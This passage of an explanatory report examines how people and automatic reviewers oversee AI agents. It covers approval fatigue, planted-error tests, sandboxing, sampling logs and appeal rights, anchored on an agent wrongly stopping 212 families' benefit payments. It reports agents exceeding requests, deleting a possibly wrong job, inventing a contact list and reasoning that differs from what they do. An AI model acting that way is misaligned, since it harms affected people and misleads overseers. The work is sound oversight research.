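| Plan | "Find the families, stop their payments, write to them" | No | All the harm |
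| Tool call | A command that changes 212 records | Only if the official looks up which nurseries it covers | All the harm |
| Finished work | A summary listing 212 stopped payments and 212 letters | Only if the official checks some of the families | Further missed payments |
| Log | A search that returned two nursery numbers | Yes, to someone who reads that line | Further missed payments, and a repeat of the mistake |

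Reviewing the agent's work later makes the mistake easier to find but leaves less chance to prevent harm. When the official approves the plan, the agent hasn't made the mistake yet. By the time anyone reads the log, the letters have gone out and some families may have missed a payment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

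Tighter permissions wouldn't have protected the families, because the agent needed permission to stop payments. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described agents that went beyond what they were asked to do without exceeding their permissions. Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. The office might let an agent export lists of families and send files to contractors, but not want it to send the lists to the contractors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the earlier steps and shows their combined consequences. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) list limiting the combined effects of actions among the main unsolved problems.

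The log is the fullest record, but the agent may have written part of it. Normally, the software around the model records the commands and their results, and the model writes the summary and the stated reasons. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows. They still consider the reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, but an official should compare it with the commands.

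Agents can also leave false evidence for each other. Reid and colleagues describe four agents who were organising an event when one invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An official who found the file in the records might also have believed that the list existed.

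### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's code

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits and wrote instructions before a task, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

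Reviewing the result was often slow. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while trying to understand the code the agent had written. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

So they found ways to save time. Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Some took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although an agent may also have written the tests. Others skimmed the changes for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent, and one had released a feature in Go, a programming language that person had not known a month earlier.

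Probably none of these shortcuts would catch the mistake about the nurseries. The plan was sound, and a test checking that 212 payments had stopped would pass. The summary would look normal to someone skimming it, and an official new to the area might not know that there were two nurseries called Sunflower.

The researchers see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. Developers let agents run freely on prototypes, where mistakes do little harm. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what the code did. Dividing attention this way is reasonable as long as the reviewer can tell in advance which work matters.

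Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Longer tasks would make it riskier not to watch the agent. The interviews recorded what the developers said they did, so they can't show how many mistakes the developers missed.

### How often users approve and what they miss

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article reported an approval rate of 93%.

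Like any override rate, the 3% that users reject is hard to interpret. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can do only limited damage. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user for approval, but a second AI system reviewed them instead and refused seven. If its decisions were right, a perfectly careful person would have approved 99% of the requests.

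Deliberately planted errors are more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks each one.

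| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. If a tester had also reviewed everything it allowed, that would have stopped only six more.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If they rejected 3% of ordinary commands throughout, as real users do, their sensitivity to the difference between dangerous and ordinary commands fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which is close to approving at random. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, but the decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since those who clicked through quickly may have done so more often.

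Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people might take more care with their own files. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. Few users seem to check that carefully, but an agency with careful reviewers shouldn't replace them because of this test.

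People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve each step stopped 142 of 238 actions that went beyond the task, or about 60%. They may have done better mainly because such actions were common. Each participant saw seven of them, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. This would fit the earlier finding that people become less vigilant when automation is reliably right.

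Another group in that experiment wrote their own rules about what the agent could do. In the first randomised sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did (95% interval about 10 to 40 points), though they could spare users constant interruptions.

Users outside experiments often write very loose approval rules. About half of active Claude Code command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python", and such a command can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with approval switched off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions and that experienced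 users gave the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

A request may contain too little information for even an alert reviewer to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Reports of trouble aren't a random sample of agent use, so they can't show how often such approvals do harm.

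### Whether supervising an agent wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over a person's work, the person practises less and knows less about the current state of the task. Their attention also drifts because the agent rarely needs correcting. They are then badly prepared for the unusual cases in which they are most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

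The argument combines two processes, loss of attention and loss of skill. Attention can fade within an afternoon, and Anthropic's test offers some support for that. Skill fades over months or years, though the evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from self-reports. A break may restore someone's attention, but preserving their skill probably requires practice without the agent.

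A critic might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent requests authorisation for an action partway through a plan. That makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. An employer could test this by following new reviewers for a year and planting errors every month. If half of them also did some of the work unaided, the employer could see whether practice kept their skills up.

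The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because the summary reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training on many such approvals could lead agents to write summaries that are more confident and easier to skim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style shifts as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue. They do not claim to have observed the loop, but the risk is a good reason to keep routine approvals out of training data unless someone has checked that they were right.

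### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose an office's agents take 2,000 actions a day. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours. But 30 seconds is only enough to read a command, and finding out which Sunflower the command covers might take five minutes. The reviews would then take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

The office could instead review only some actions. If its agents behaved like those in OpenAI's snapshot, the workload would be as follows:

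| Actions that a person reviews | Number per day | At 30 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 17 hours | 167 hours |
| Those that leave the sandbox (7.2%) | 144 | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Those that an automatic reviewer refuses (0.07%) | 1.4 | Under a minute | 7 minutes |

The bottom row takes little human effort because a person sees almost nothing. If the automatic reviewer wrongly approves an action, nobody looks at it. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on artificial cases of drastic actions that the user hadn't asked for, and it refused 90.3% of them. They also warn that it doesn't review anything that happens inside the sandbox.

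A benefits office would save less than OpenAI did, because many of its agents' useful actions change somebody's record. Its agents could make changes in a copy of the database, something like a sandbox, and an official could approve them as a batch. The official would then make one decision about 212 families, with time to look at the list.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which agent actions a person reviews. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states a similar principle, under which low-risk actions go ahead and higher-risk ones stop for review.

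This approach depends on how an agency decides which actions are reversible. The agency should judge whether it can undo the effect on the person concerned, which is often harder than undoing a change to the database. For example, an official can restart a stopped payment with one command, but by then a family may already have missed the rent.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. One person working eight hours can give five minutes to 96 requests, so an office with two reviewers would limit its agents to 192 such requests a day. Without a limit, reviewers will probably keep up by reading less, though managers may dislike having expensive software wait for people.

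### What each design would require

The three review designs all have versions for agents, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Design | Version for agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused review | Planting errors among approval requests | Tested as a way to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
| Accuracy-focused review | Checking samples of logs and finished work | Proposed for agents |
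| Professional-judgment review | Expert sign-off on a few consequential steps | In use, with only indirect evidence that it works |
| Adversarial review | Notice, a way to contest, and reversal for people affected | Proposed for agents |

### Planted errors and samples of finished work

An organisation can plant errors in the requests its reviewers already receive, so it does not need to build anything new. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure rather than review well.

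Reid and colleagues also suggest that an organisation have people decide real past requests with plenty of time, then compare the results with how reviewers handle the same requests at normal speed. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad requests with enough time and 20% at normal speed, the organisation should change the workload before it blames the reviewers.

An agency should sample the people affected as well as the agent's actions, because a sample of actions can easily miss a single action that affects many people. If one command stopped all 212 payments, a random sample of 96 of the day's 2,000 actions would have less than a 5% chance of including it. A random sample of 10 of the 212 families would have about an 88% chance of including at least one from the open nursery. At five minutes a family, checking them would take 50 minutes.

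Reid and colleagues also propose that reviewers reconstruct some finished tasks from the records and say what happened, why, and when someone could have stepped in. This tests the log as well as the reviewer. If several capable people can't work out why the payments stopped, the log is inadequate, and a family who complained would be unlikely to get a proper answer.

The sample should include actions that an automatic reviewer approved, and someone outside the company that supplies the reviewer should grade them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals graded itself leniently when it had to report its accuracy to Congress, and a company that sells an agent has a similar reason to be lenient. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that public servants whose work relies on AI must be able to verify that it functions correctly. An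 office that received only the supplier's error rate couldn't verify this.

### Expert sign-off on a few steps

Users appear to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. The difference is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that users catch more mistakes, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. A sound plan can also go wrong later, as it did for the families.

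In that task, an expert should probably approve both the plan and the command that stops the payments. The screen could describe the command by its effect, as "stops payments to 212 families at two nurseries", so that the expert could see the mistake in a few seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests also show whether the user can undo the action.

It may help to show reviewers the effect of an action before the agent's explanation. The AI system behind Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the system performed worse. People may respond differently, but human evaluators of health innovations also agreed with the AI more often when it gave written reasons, and their decisions didn't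 improve.

It also matters who approves an action. With coding agents, it is usually the person who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating these roles so that the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving. OpenAI separated them in its software because an agent trained to complete a task may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. An official with a target for closed cases is in a similar position.

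The expert also needs the power to act. Reid and colleagues say reviewers must be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse pending changes. If the agent has passed work to other agents, stopping it should stop them too. Otherwise a reviewer could stop the first agent while another agent carried on sending letters.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the rules for government agencies, which often know more than the legislators and courts that supervise them. He suggests giving AI limited tasks with clear aims and having a person approve very large changes. His examples concern AI companies' own safety work, but the idea is easy to apply elsewhere. The benefits office could require sign-off for any command that stopped payments to more than, say, 20 families. It would have to count related commands together, or an agent that stopped the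 payments one at a time would never need approval.

Schmitz and Bryson add that responsibility must stay with identifiable people. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between a machine and an institution, and argue that these result from design choices. Requiring an official's signature isn't enough to prevent this. If the office gave the official 30 seconds to approve an unreadable command, the manager who set up the process should answer for the mistake.

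### Notice and reversal for the people affected

A developer whose agent deletes the wrong file will probably notice, but the 40 families have no part in the approval process and may learn about the mistake only when the money doesn't arrive. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably met all three requirements.

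Most tools for supervising agents let the user object, but in public administration the person with the best reason to object is usually someone affected by the decision. Caputo points out that these people often have local knowledge that the decision-maker lacks. Any of the 40 families could tell the office that their nursery was open, a fact no reviewer could learn from the plan.

The office could write to all 212 families a week before stopping the payments. The letter would give the real reason, that the office's records list their nursery as closed, and explain how to correct the records. If each of the 40 families independently had only a 5% chance of replying in time, the chance of at least one reply would still be about 87%. The official who read it would have to look for the cause as well as restoring that family's payment.

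Agents could make that last step easier than it was in Robodebt. A good log lists every record that a command changed, so an official who finds one wrong result can find the others in minutes. An office could also set up its system so that one successful objection automatically suspends the whole command until someone has checked it. But the office would still have to use the list. In Robodebt, the Australian department had information about who else was affected, yet it kept averaging people's incomes after losing at the tribunal.

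Reid and colleagues describe how harm can emerge from many individually reasonable actions by several agents, where even a complete log won't identify a decisive step. In such cases, a family should only have to show that the result is wrong, and the office should have to correct it whichever agent contributed to it.

Reversing an agent's action also requires more than correcting the database. Restarting a payment doesn't refund a late fee or recover a nursery place that a family gave up. The office might have to pay compensation, and it should include that cost when it decides which steps an agent can take without approval.

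A week's notice would also cost money, because the office would keep paying for 172 families whose nursery really had closed. The office could limit the expense by giving notice only before an agent takes away money or a right, and letting other changes go ahead at once.
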